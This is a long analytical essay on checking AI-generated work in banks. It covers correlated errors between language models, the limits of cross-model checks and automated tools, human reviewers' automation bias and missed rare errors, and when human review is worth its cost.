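Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even across companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found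 an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

The following example shows how much this can weaken a check. A drafting model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. A second model, also wrong 10% of the time, answers the same questions, and the software flags every disagreement. An error gets through only if both models give the same wrong answer. In the first column, the models err independently and each question has three equally likely wrong answers. In the other two columns, the second model is assumed to be wrong on half of the drafting model's 100 errors. When both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one of these columns, a rate taken from Kim and colleagues, and 87% in the other, which Manrique and colleagues found among models that failed the same question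 on Colombian law.

| | Independent errors | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | Same wrong answer 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims on which both models are wrong | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors that get through | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Catch rate | 97% | 70% | 56% |
| Error rate among claims on which the models agree | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Even in the last column, agreement roughly halves the error rate, from 10% to 4.9%. But a bank that assumed the models' errors were independent would expect one error in 250 claims they agreed on, and would get about one in 20. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because they offer only a few wrong answers. Two models that invent a debt figure are unlikely to invent the same one, although they may both misread the same poor scan.

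Voting has similar limits. When Manrique and colleagues took the majority answer of all 15 models, it was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and would be useful to someone who didn't know which was best, so their conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guessers would manage 98.7% with four options per question. The figure therefore doesn't support their inference that the models collectively know the answers. Some of the errors the models shared came from faulty questions, including one about a document they had not received.

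However, there is good evidence that agreement among different models can help identify better answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared two ways of choosing among several answers that a model gave to the same question. Choosing by agreement among different models beat using a single model's check on all seven benchmarks. With a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the score rose from 30.0% to 56.7% on one benchmark and from 95.9% to 97.6% on another. The panel's models evidently did not share so many errors that their agreement was worthless.

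It is harder to tell whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The experiment was small, and Song excluded some sessions that had failed or had unreliable records.

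Adding checks brings diminishing returns if they share a blind spot. Suppose no available model can detect 20 of the 100 errors, and each check independently catches 70% of the other 80. One check catches 56 errors, two catch 73 and three catch 78, but no number of checks will catch more than 80. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* calls this limit a blind-spot ceiling.

Shared errors also distort estimates of accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A bank that uses one model to estimate another's error rate may therefore underestimate it. The bank can correct for this by having analysts grade some of the same answers.

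### Calculators, databases and proof checkers

Ordinary software avoids the problem of shared errors because it follows fixed rules. A calculator given the right inputs will show that interest cover fell from 6.0 to 4.0. A reconciliation program compares each figure in the memo with the matching entry in the bank's database and reports any difference. If one showed debt of €12 million and the other €21 million, the program would flag it every time.

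Someone has to decide which entry in the accounts each figure in the memo should match. If the accounts list bank loans, leases and a loan from the owner separately, a program may compare "debt" in the memo with the wrong line. If a language model does the matching, the check is again exposed to the model's errors. The memo's sentence about easier interest payments would also pass reconciliation, because its only figure is right, unless someone had told the program to calculate interest cover for both years and compare them.

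A link checker is a simple, exact tool whose effect has been measured. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that ten models and research agents had apparently invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. Their 83-line program requests each page and, if it is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If there is no copy, the address probably never existed. When models could use the program to correct their own citations, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

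For both models, the program could not classify about a fifth of the links, often because sites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. A working link shows only that the page exists, so most of the unsupported claims that Onweller and colleagues found would have passed this test.

Proof checkers verify arguments mechanically. In Lean, which checked OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, an author writes out the definitions and the statement as well as the proof, and the software rejects any invalid step, however persuasive.

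Lean verifies the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the author meant. For example, subtraction in Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 5 − 6 = 0. If someone defines profit as sales minus costs and enters both as natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that no company ever makes a loss, because every step is valid and the mistake is in the definition. Similarly, a program that tests interest cover against the minimum in a loan agreement can get the arithmetic right but use the wrong definition of profit.

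### The Journal of Operational Risk pilot

In practice, a bank would combine several checks with rules on how staff use the tool. In *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* (2026), published in the June issue of the Journal of Operational Risk, Krishan Kumar Sharma piloted such a package on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents. The journal's editor describes Sharma as an expert from Citigroup (Cruz, 2026, *Editor's Letter*). With "structured governance", the hallucination rate fell from 14.2% to 3.1%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

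The pilot used a fixed version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so an unannounced model update could not have caused the improvement. But the 14.2% therefore describes a model more than three years old. Newer models may make fewer of the errors these controls catch, so the same controls might achieve less. The documents were also public, and GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training, which wouldn't be true of a bank's internal files.

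A share of 100 excerpts would be a whole percentage, so 14.2% must be something else, perhaps the share of individual claims or an average over repeated runs. If it is the share of claims, the p-value may be too low, because several false claims in one excerpt can have a single cause. Even at a rate of 3.1% per claim, about 72% of memos with 40 claims would still contain at least one error if errors were independent (1 − 0.969⁴⁰).

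The pilot tested the controls as a package, so a bank can't tell from the result which ones are worth paying for. The result may also depend on who graded the outputs and whether they knew which came from the controlled version, since graders who know may favour it unintentionally. The pilot is encouraging evidence that controls can reduce hallucinations, but other banks shouldn't expect the same 3.1% rate.

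### What is left for a person

A wrong premise can pass most of these checks. If an analyst mistakenly enters €12 million in the request as the company's debt, ten samples will probably all repeat the figure, and so will a second model that receives the same request. A calculator will work out ratios correctly from the wrong figure. Reconciliation would catch the error only if it used a separate copy of the accounts.

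Omissions are hard to catch because most automated checks start from what the memo contains. If the memo leaves out that the company's largest customer has given notice, there is no sentence to test. A program can require a section on customers, but if the notice isn't in the bank's files, someone has to ask the company.

Automated checks can't verify a conclusion when there is no source to compare it with. For example, a packaging company's accounts don't state whether interest cover of four is enough if the company may lose its largest customer. A model may call the cover adequate in all ten samples, but this shows only that the model is consistent. A credit officer has to weigh the risk and decide whether the bank should take it.

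Catching consistent errors requires a different source of evidence, which a human reviewer doesn't automatically provide. An analyst who reads the same poor scan may also see €12 million, but will see the correct €21 million after asking the company for the original. A bank also has to look for these errors among outputs that passed the checks. In the two-model example with 60% agreement on wrong answers, 30 errors remain among the 880 claims on which the models agree. Analysts who review only disagreements will miss all 30, while a random sample of 100 agreed claims would contain about three.

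## How well human reviewers catch errors

Human reviewers, like automated checks, have a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs they flag by mistake.

Suppose a bank's tool drafts 1,000 credit memos, and 20 of them contain a serious error. A credit officer who catches 70% of the bad memos and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will catch 14 bad memos, miss 6, and flag 49 sound ones. Only 14 of the 63 flagged memos (22%) therefore contain a serious error. The officer approves the other 937 memos, including the 6 bad ones, so the error rate falls from 2% in the drafts to about 0.6% in the approved memos.

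### Ability and threshold

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every memo catches every error. Psychologists therefore distinguish between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from sound ones and the reviewer's threshold for objecting. In the standard model, the reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each memo and flags it if that level exceeds the threshold. Suspicion of sound memos follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for wrong memos has the same shape but a higher mean.

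The credit officer's two rates correspond to a mean of 2.17 for wrong memos and a threshold of 1.64. If the officer raises the threshold to 2.33, their ability stays the same, but the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 1% and the catch rate drops from 70% to 44%.

A higher threshold makes sense when errors are rare, because most objections would otherwise be mistaken. But it can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. In the table, the bank switches to a model that makes half as many errors.

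| Per 1,000 memos | Old model | Better model, same threshold | Better model, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad memos | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Caught | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Missed | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Sound memos flagged | 49 | 50 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 12% | 31% |

In the last column, about as many errors get through as with the old model, although the officer wastes much less time on sound memos.

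### Why people miss rare errors

Experts miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

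The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. This fits a higher threshold for flagging a case in the clinic, although the difference could be due to chance. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, with what seemed to be real patients.

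Reviewers still usually miss fewer errors in total when errors are rarer. At the rates in this study, 1,000 cases would include 60 missed cancers if half the patients had cancer, but 3 if 1% did. A bank that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the memos are wrong may overestimate them, measuring a catch rate of 88% and then getting 70% in daily work, where errors are rarer.

More reviewers do not always catch more errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more.

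If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability p, a majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7 this is 78%, so voting helps. For p = 0.489, the students' average, it is 48%, slightly worse than one reviewer alone. If a bank instead sent a memo back whenever any of the three objected, independent reviewers with the students' catch rate would find 87% of the errors, but they would also flag many more sound memos. Real reviewers would find fewer errors, because errors are rare and that makes all of the reviewers reluctant to object.

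People judge these images in seconds, whereas a credit memo takes minutes to read. An experiment with programmers is closer to reviewing a memo. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though the researchers had warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

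Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were harder than others, but the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. A single good output may be enough to make people relax. Two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a defect, whereas someone reviewing a good model's work may see 50 sound outputs between errors.

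### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. For example, a credit officer might calculate that interest cover has fallen, read in an AI-generated memo that interest has become easier to pay, and go with the memo. Complacency is a related problem in which people monitor a system less because it usually works, such as when an officer skims a memo because the last 50 were fine. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military explained both as problems in how people allocate attention.

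The effect can be very large. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
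|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were only categories, with no persuasive text. A language model also explains its answers in confident prose, which could make errors harder to catch. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* gives this as a reason people find models credible, but *Augmentation or erosion* calls the effect plausible and notes that the studies it reviewed did not test it directly. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give reviewers the same wrong conclusion in both polished and clumsy prose.

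*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of cases, with or without time pressure, but under time pressure the experts' final estimates in those cases were further from the truth. Regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less when they were in a hurry, so time pressure may matter more where people can choose how much to check.

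Reviewers could get worse at catching errors over several years as they lose practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in the 1980s that automation leaves people to supervise work while taking away the experience they need to step in. One interviewed user said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. This is only an anecdote, but experiments suggest that reviewers need to know the subject. Beginners in the programming experiment fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more senior training were also much less prone to automation bias.

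A bank can't easily replace an experienced credit analyst with someone who has taken a course on AI. It also needs to think about where its next experienced analysts will come from, because junior staff who never write a credit memo themselves may not learn to recognise a bad one.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to which outputs need a second look. In 79% of the cases where participants in the programming experiment missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. The amount they typed or moved the cursor was a poor indicator of success. They spent a larger share of the time not typing at all on the tasks where they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading. A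 bank that monitors clicks to check whether reviewers are working could therefore easily misjudge them.

### Professionals given wrong advice

In the best-known early experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic business tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. On most tasks, those with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work. But the researchers designed one task that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. Consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. A current model might well solve that task, but the experiment is still relevant because the work resembles credit analysis and the consultants could have found the answer themselves.

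Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. This makes sense if people often cannot tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. Newer medical trials fit this pattern, including a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026). AI improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but physicians with AI did not clearly beat AI alone.

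*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, they worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's.

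Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, according to AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare innovation. AI-Rx attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from how much the correct advice helped. The trial does show that the course and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT were not enough to protect the physicians.

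Other experiments have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of these it led the pathologist into an error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions with AI help switched to a wrong answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. They more often erred by ignoring correct advice.

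The studies disagree partly because they use different denominators. The 12 harmful readings in the lung trial are 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those with a wrong AI prediction. The first figure depends heavily on the AI's accuracy, so it can look reassuring even if reviewers accept most of the AI's errors. The second comes closer to measuring how well reviewers catch errors. It is still low compared with the mammogram experiment, perhaps because the radiologists there saw only a rating from the AI and had just seen ten correct ones.

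The quiz experiment also suggests a risk for banks that use several models to check one another. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the teams abandoned a correct one in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall. Telling a credit officer that three models approved a memo may therefore make the officer less likely to catch an error the models share.

### What banks report

Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem*, a June article in American Banker, that bank leaders and industry observers are starting to worry about automation complacency, in which bored staff miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

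For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), the compliance software company Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April. Given only four options, 34% chose automation bias as the human factor that most threatened their AI safety framework, ahead of misaligned incentives at 27%. The survey shows that many bankers recognise the problem, but it recorded only opinions and doesn't estimate what share of errors reviewers in banking catch.

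Human judgement may help lenders in ways that proofreading tests do not measure. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, asks why many car lenders keep human underwriters if automated underwriting works well. She hypothesises that people protect the lender when conditions change in ways that the model's training data did not cover. An underwriter who knows that a local factory is about to close could prevent bad loans, even if they would overlook a wrong figure in a memo.

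### Planting known errors

Planting errors and giving reviewers feedback on them has some of the best experimental support of any remedy for missed rare errors. Airports in many countries already do this. Software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener afterwards that it was a test.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding known targets helps people find rare ones. They had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known T, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the T in the ordinary trials too, and false alarms stayed rare. The students also took slightly longer to decide that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. A further experiment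 suggested that the extra targets helped mainly because they made targets seem more common, and less because of the feedback.

The benefit was narrow. When the students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the planted trials. If a bank plants only wrong debt figures, its reviewers may therefore become good at finding wrong figures but still miss an invented supply contract. The bank would also need to plant bad conclusions and omissions, which are harder to write convincingly, and it must keep all planted errors out of real loan files.

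Planting known errors may also lead reviewers to flag more items, including correct ones. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people competed for prizes on a platform by labelling images of blood cells. One image in three had a known answer, and participants received feedback on those images. Among the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the share of cancerous cells among the known images rose from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the same trade-off in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues. They tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and the only one that helped was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*,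 planting cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

Planted errors also let a bank estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%. If they also find 14 real errors, there were probably about 20, of which they missed 6. The estimate is rough, because finding 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 46% to 88%, or between 2 and 17 missed errors. It also assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

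Feedback on past work may help reviewers even without planted errors. Participants in the programming experiment saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the next three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. But every participant got this feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

### Showing sources

Seeing a model's sources helps reviewers when the model is right but can mislead them when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered questions on skin diseases alone. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right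 answers to wrong ones.

The results behind the average differ greatly. The table covers cases in which only the physician or only the model was right at first.

| | Physician thought a source supported the model | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

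Physicians who recognized that the cited sources didn't support the model's wrong answer almost always rejected it, while those who thought a source supported it usually accepted it. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the quality of the sources, so this doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The number of wrong answers was also small.

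The result gives banks a reason to show sources, but not to treat the presence of a source as verification. The most dangerous citations are to real pages on the right topic that do not quite support the claim, and current models produce many of them. Asking reviewers to mark the exact line that supports each important claim might help, but this experiment did not test that.

Explanations do not always protect reviewers from an AI's errors. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

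### Forming a view first

Writing down their own answer before seeing the model's gives reviewers something to compare it with, but it does not remove automation bias. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment did this, and when they were right and the model was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave an initial estimate. They abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong ones after good advice. Answering first might still reduce automation bias, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

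Everett and colleagues compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. In both cases, physicians made better diagnoses than with conventional resources. This is good evidence that either order can help, but weak support for requiring a human opinion first.

The method also takes time, because an officer who forms a full view of a borrower has done much of the work the tool was supposed to save. It would be quicker to calculate only two or three decisive figures, such as debt and interest cover, before opening the memo. This would expose the faulty conclusion about the packaging company's interest payments, provided the officer trusts the calculation more than the memo.

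### Confidence displays and speed bumps

A confidence display could direct a reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of such a display with 72 AI-trained physicians. According to the trial registry DecenTrialz, the display combines the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Its usefulness depends on how accurate the confidence figures are. If a model misreads a scanned document the same way every time, the display may show green next to the wrong debt figure, giving the officer one more reason to approve it.

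Showing alternatives is another way to convey doubt. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right. When it was wrong, which is when a bank would most need the display to help, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

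Asking reviewers how confident they are has produced better results, at least for groups. In Epping and colleagues' field experiment, some participants gave the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. The researchers used images with known answers to correct each person's tendency to guess too low or too high, then averaged nine people's probabilities and corrected the average in the same way. When cancerous cells made up 20% of both sets of images, the corrected averages missed about 9% of them, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%, while combined yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Correcting only the individual probabilities, and not the group average, made things worse, with individual participants missing around 60%. Few banks would have nine people read every memo, so this method suits large numbers of short checks better than loan approvals.

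Some companies deliberately slow people down. MIT Sloan describes an experiment with the consulting firm Accenture that added "speed bumps" to a language model's output. UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* reports that in one such study, small delays or prompts to review the text led people to catch more errors without taking much longer. Commonwealth Bank of Australia is exploring the approach with MIT, according to CommBank (2026). The results are promising, but the accounts come from the researcher and organisations involved. Becker and colleagues note that a forced delay did not eliminate misses of rare targets in visual search, so a pause probably works only if it gets people to check something specific.

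### Rotation and rewards

The argument for rotating reviewers is mostly common sense. People tire of repetitive checking, and a fresh reviewer may be more alert. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted targets to detect when a reviewer's performance drops and they need a break, which would be better than a fixed schedule. But if the programming result holds more widely, a reviewer's attention can fade after one good output, long before any practical rotation would replace them.

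Rewards are also largely untested as a way to reduce misses of rare items. Epping and colleagues paid prizes of up to $30 for accuracy in every arm of their field experiment, so the experiment can't isolate the prizes' effect. Even with the prizes, individual participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of cancerous cells when the known images had the same low share of them as the other images.

If a bank paid reviewers for each error they found, they would probably object more readily, catching more errors but also raising more false alarms. The bank could limit the false alarms by scoring reviewers on planted errors and on memos it knows to be sound. Wolters Kluwer warns about the opposite incentive, which is probably more common. A credit officer whose bonus depends on the number of memos approved each day has a financial reason not to keep looking for errors.

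## Which tasks still need a person to check the output

Human review takes time on every output, including the sound ones, and still misses some errors. A bank can't afford to have a person read everything its models write, so it has to choose. Four questions help:

1. How likely is an error?
2. How much would it cost if nobody caught it?
3. Could the bank reverse the damage?
4. Could someone confirm that the output is correct for less than it would cost to redo the work?

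The fourth question is how hard the output is to check. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but checking a finished grid takes a minute, and a program can do it instantly, so it hardly matters how reliable the solver was. But to properly check a forecast that a company will repay its loan, a reviewer has to redo much of the analysis.

### When review pays

The answers can go into a simple rule. Review pays when

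error rate × catch rate × loss per missed error > cost of review

Suppose 2% of a tool's outputs contain a serious error, a reviewer catches 60% of them, and each missed error costs £5,000 on average. Reviewing an output then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × £5,000 = £60, so a review that costs £20 is worth doing. If a better model makes serious errors in only 0.1% of outputs, the saving falls to £3 and the review is no longer worth its cost. Review breaks even at an error rate of 0.67%, or one output in 150. These figures, like those in the table, are illustrative.

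| | Error rate | Catch rate | Loss per missed error | Saving per review | Worth £20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 60% | £5,000 | £60 | Yes |
| Better model | 0.1% | 60% | £5,000 | £3 | No |
| Better model, higher stakes | 0.1% | 60% | £50,000 | £30 | Yes |
| A program removes 70% of errors first | 0.6% | 60% | £5,000 | £18 | No |
| Inattentive reviewer | 2% | 15% | £5,000 | £15 | No |

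If a program has already removed the easy errors, the reviewer will probably catch fewer than 60% of the rest, which further weakens the case for review. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, and each false alarm takes £100 of an analyst's time to clear, the cost of a review rises from £20 to about £25.

Errors that can be reversed cause smaller losses. If customers complain early enough for the bank to correct half of the errors at £200 each, the average loss per error falls from £5,000 to £2,600, and a review in the starting case saves £31 instead of £60.

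A bank whose tool errs in 0.1% of outputs should still review some outputs, because otherwise it wouldn't notice if an update pushed the rate back up to 2%. Reviewing a random 5% of outputs costs only £1 per output on average.

### What the rule leaves out

A bank usually uses past errors to estimate its average loss per error, but the worst errors may not have happened yet. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost £5,000 each and the other costs £50 million. The true average is about £55,000, so a review would save £33 even at an error rate of 0.1%. But a bank that has recorded 200 errors has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of never having seen a £50 million error, and would then probably estimate the average at £5,000. The rule also treats one loss of £50 million as equal to 10,000 losses of £5,000, although only the single large loss might make the bank fail.

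When a bank decides whether a person should check a model's output, it also counts only its own losses. If 40 banks use the same model and it misses a weakness in commercial property loans, they may all cut lending at the same time when those loans go bad. Property prices would then fall and sound borrowers would suffer too, but none of the banks would have included that harm in its decision.

Some checks are compulsory regardless of how much they save. For example, a lawyer has to verify the authorities cited in a court filing even if looking them up costs more than the expected fine.

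Customers may also want a person to decide. Someone refused a mortgage may have circumstances that the form didn't cover, and want to explain them to someone who can change the decision. If such reviews overturned one refusal in a thousand, they might well fail the cost rule, but they would still let every applicant explain their case to a person.

### Six financial tasks

Error rates depend on the tool and the documents, so a bank has to measure its own. The table gives rough answers to the other three questions.

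| Task | Harm from a missed error | Reversible? | Cheaper to check than redo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a meeting | Usually small | Usually | Yes |
| Drafting a credit memo | Large | Until the bank pays out the loan | The figures, but not the judgement |
| Answering a customer about a product | Small once, large if repeated | Often, with compensation | Yes, if the terms are clear |
| Writing a suspicious-activity report | Large | Rarely | The transactions, but not the suspicion |
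| Preparing a regulatory return | Moderate to large | Mostly, by refiling | The totals, but not the reading of the rules |
| Central bank policy analysis | Potentially enormous | Slowly, if at all | Rarely |

Summarizing a meeting requires reasoning to distinguish decisions from suggestions. If the finance director suggests moving a deadline to June and the chair later decides to keep the original date, a summary that gives June as the new deadline is wrong. The recording or the participants' own notes provide independent evidence for checking the summary. For a routine meeting, letting the participants read the summary and object is enough.

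The same task needs more care when other people will rely on the summary as a record. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports that social workers' use of these tools is affecting the integrity of written documents and creating "significant risks" for family justice. A bank that summarises a call in which a customer complains or agrees to a loan should keep the recording and have someone check the summary against it.

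Judging from the accounts whether the company can repay is the step in a credit memo that needs reasoning. The packaging company's operating profit covers its interest four times. If profit fell by another €2 million, cover would drop to 2.4 times. The credit officer has to judge how likely that is and whether the company could still repay. To check the facts, the officer needs a copy of the accounts that did not pass through the drafting tool, the bank's own repayment records, and a call to the company about the supply contract. MY-CPE, a training provider for accountants, recommends basic checks that include tracing figures to their sources and reconciling them across schedules.

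The possible loss is large enough to justify a proper review. If the understated debt led the bank to charge one percentage point too little on a €12 million loan, it would lose €120,000 a year. If reviewers caught 60% of such errors, spending €72 on reviewing each memo would be justified even if only 0.1% of memos contained one. The review has to happen before the bank pays out the loan, because the bank may be unable to change the terms afterwards.

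Answering a customer's question about a product means applying general terms to that customer's case. Suppose a mortgage allows the borrower to repay 10% of the balance each year without a charge, and a customer who owes £140,000 asks about repaying £15,000. The limit is £14,000, so the charge applies to the remaining £1,000. A model could get the terms or the customer's details wrong, so a checker would compare its answer with the current terms and the customer's account. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (Debevoise, 2025) describes a warning from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, that a model that misstates client information could lead to flawed decisions later.

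A person can't approve thousands of chatbot answers a day, but many customers ask the same things. Staff can check the answers to the most common questions once, have the chatbot give the approved text, and take over when a case is unusual.

Banks send suspicious-activity reports to the authorities when they suspect money laundering or other crimes. Deciding whether an innocent explanation fits the facts is the step that requires reasoning. For example, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A restaurant that deposits $9,500 in cash six days in a row may be trying to avoid being reported, or may take in about that much each day. An investigator would compare the deposits with the transaction records, deposits from earlier years and what the bank knows about the size of the business.

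Bad reports are hard to undo because a bank generally may not tell customers that it has reported them, so customers can't correct the facts. An investigator should therefore check every report before the bank files it. The bank also needs to check a sample of the cases the model did not flag, since these produce no report that anyone could question. In *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, Karataev (2026) argues that success in this work depends increasingly on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence, and less on getting information faster.

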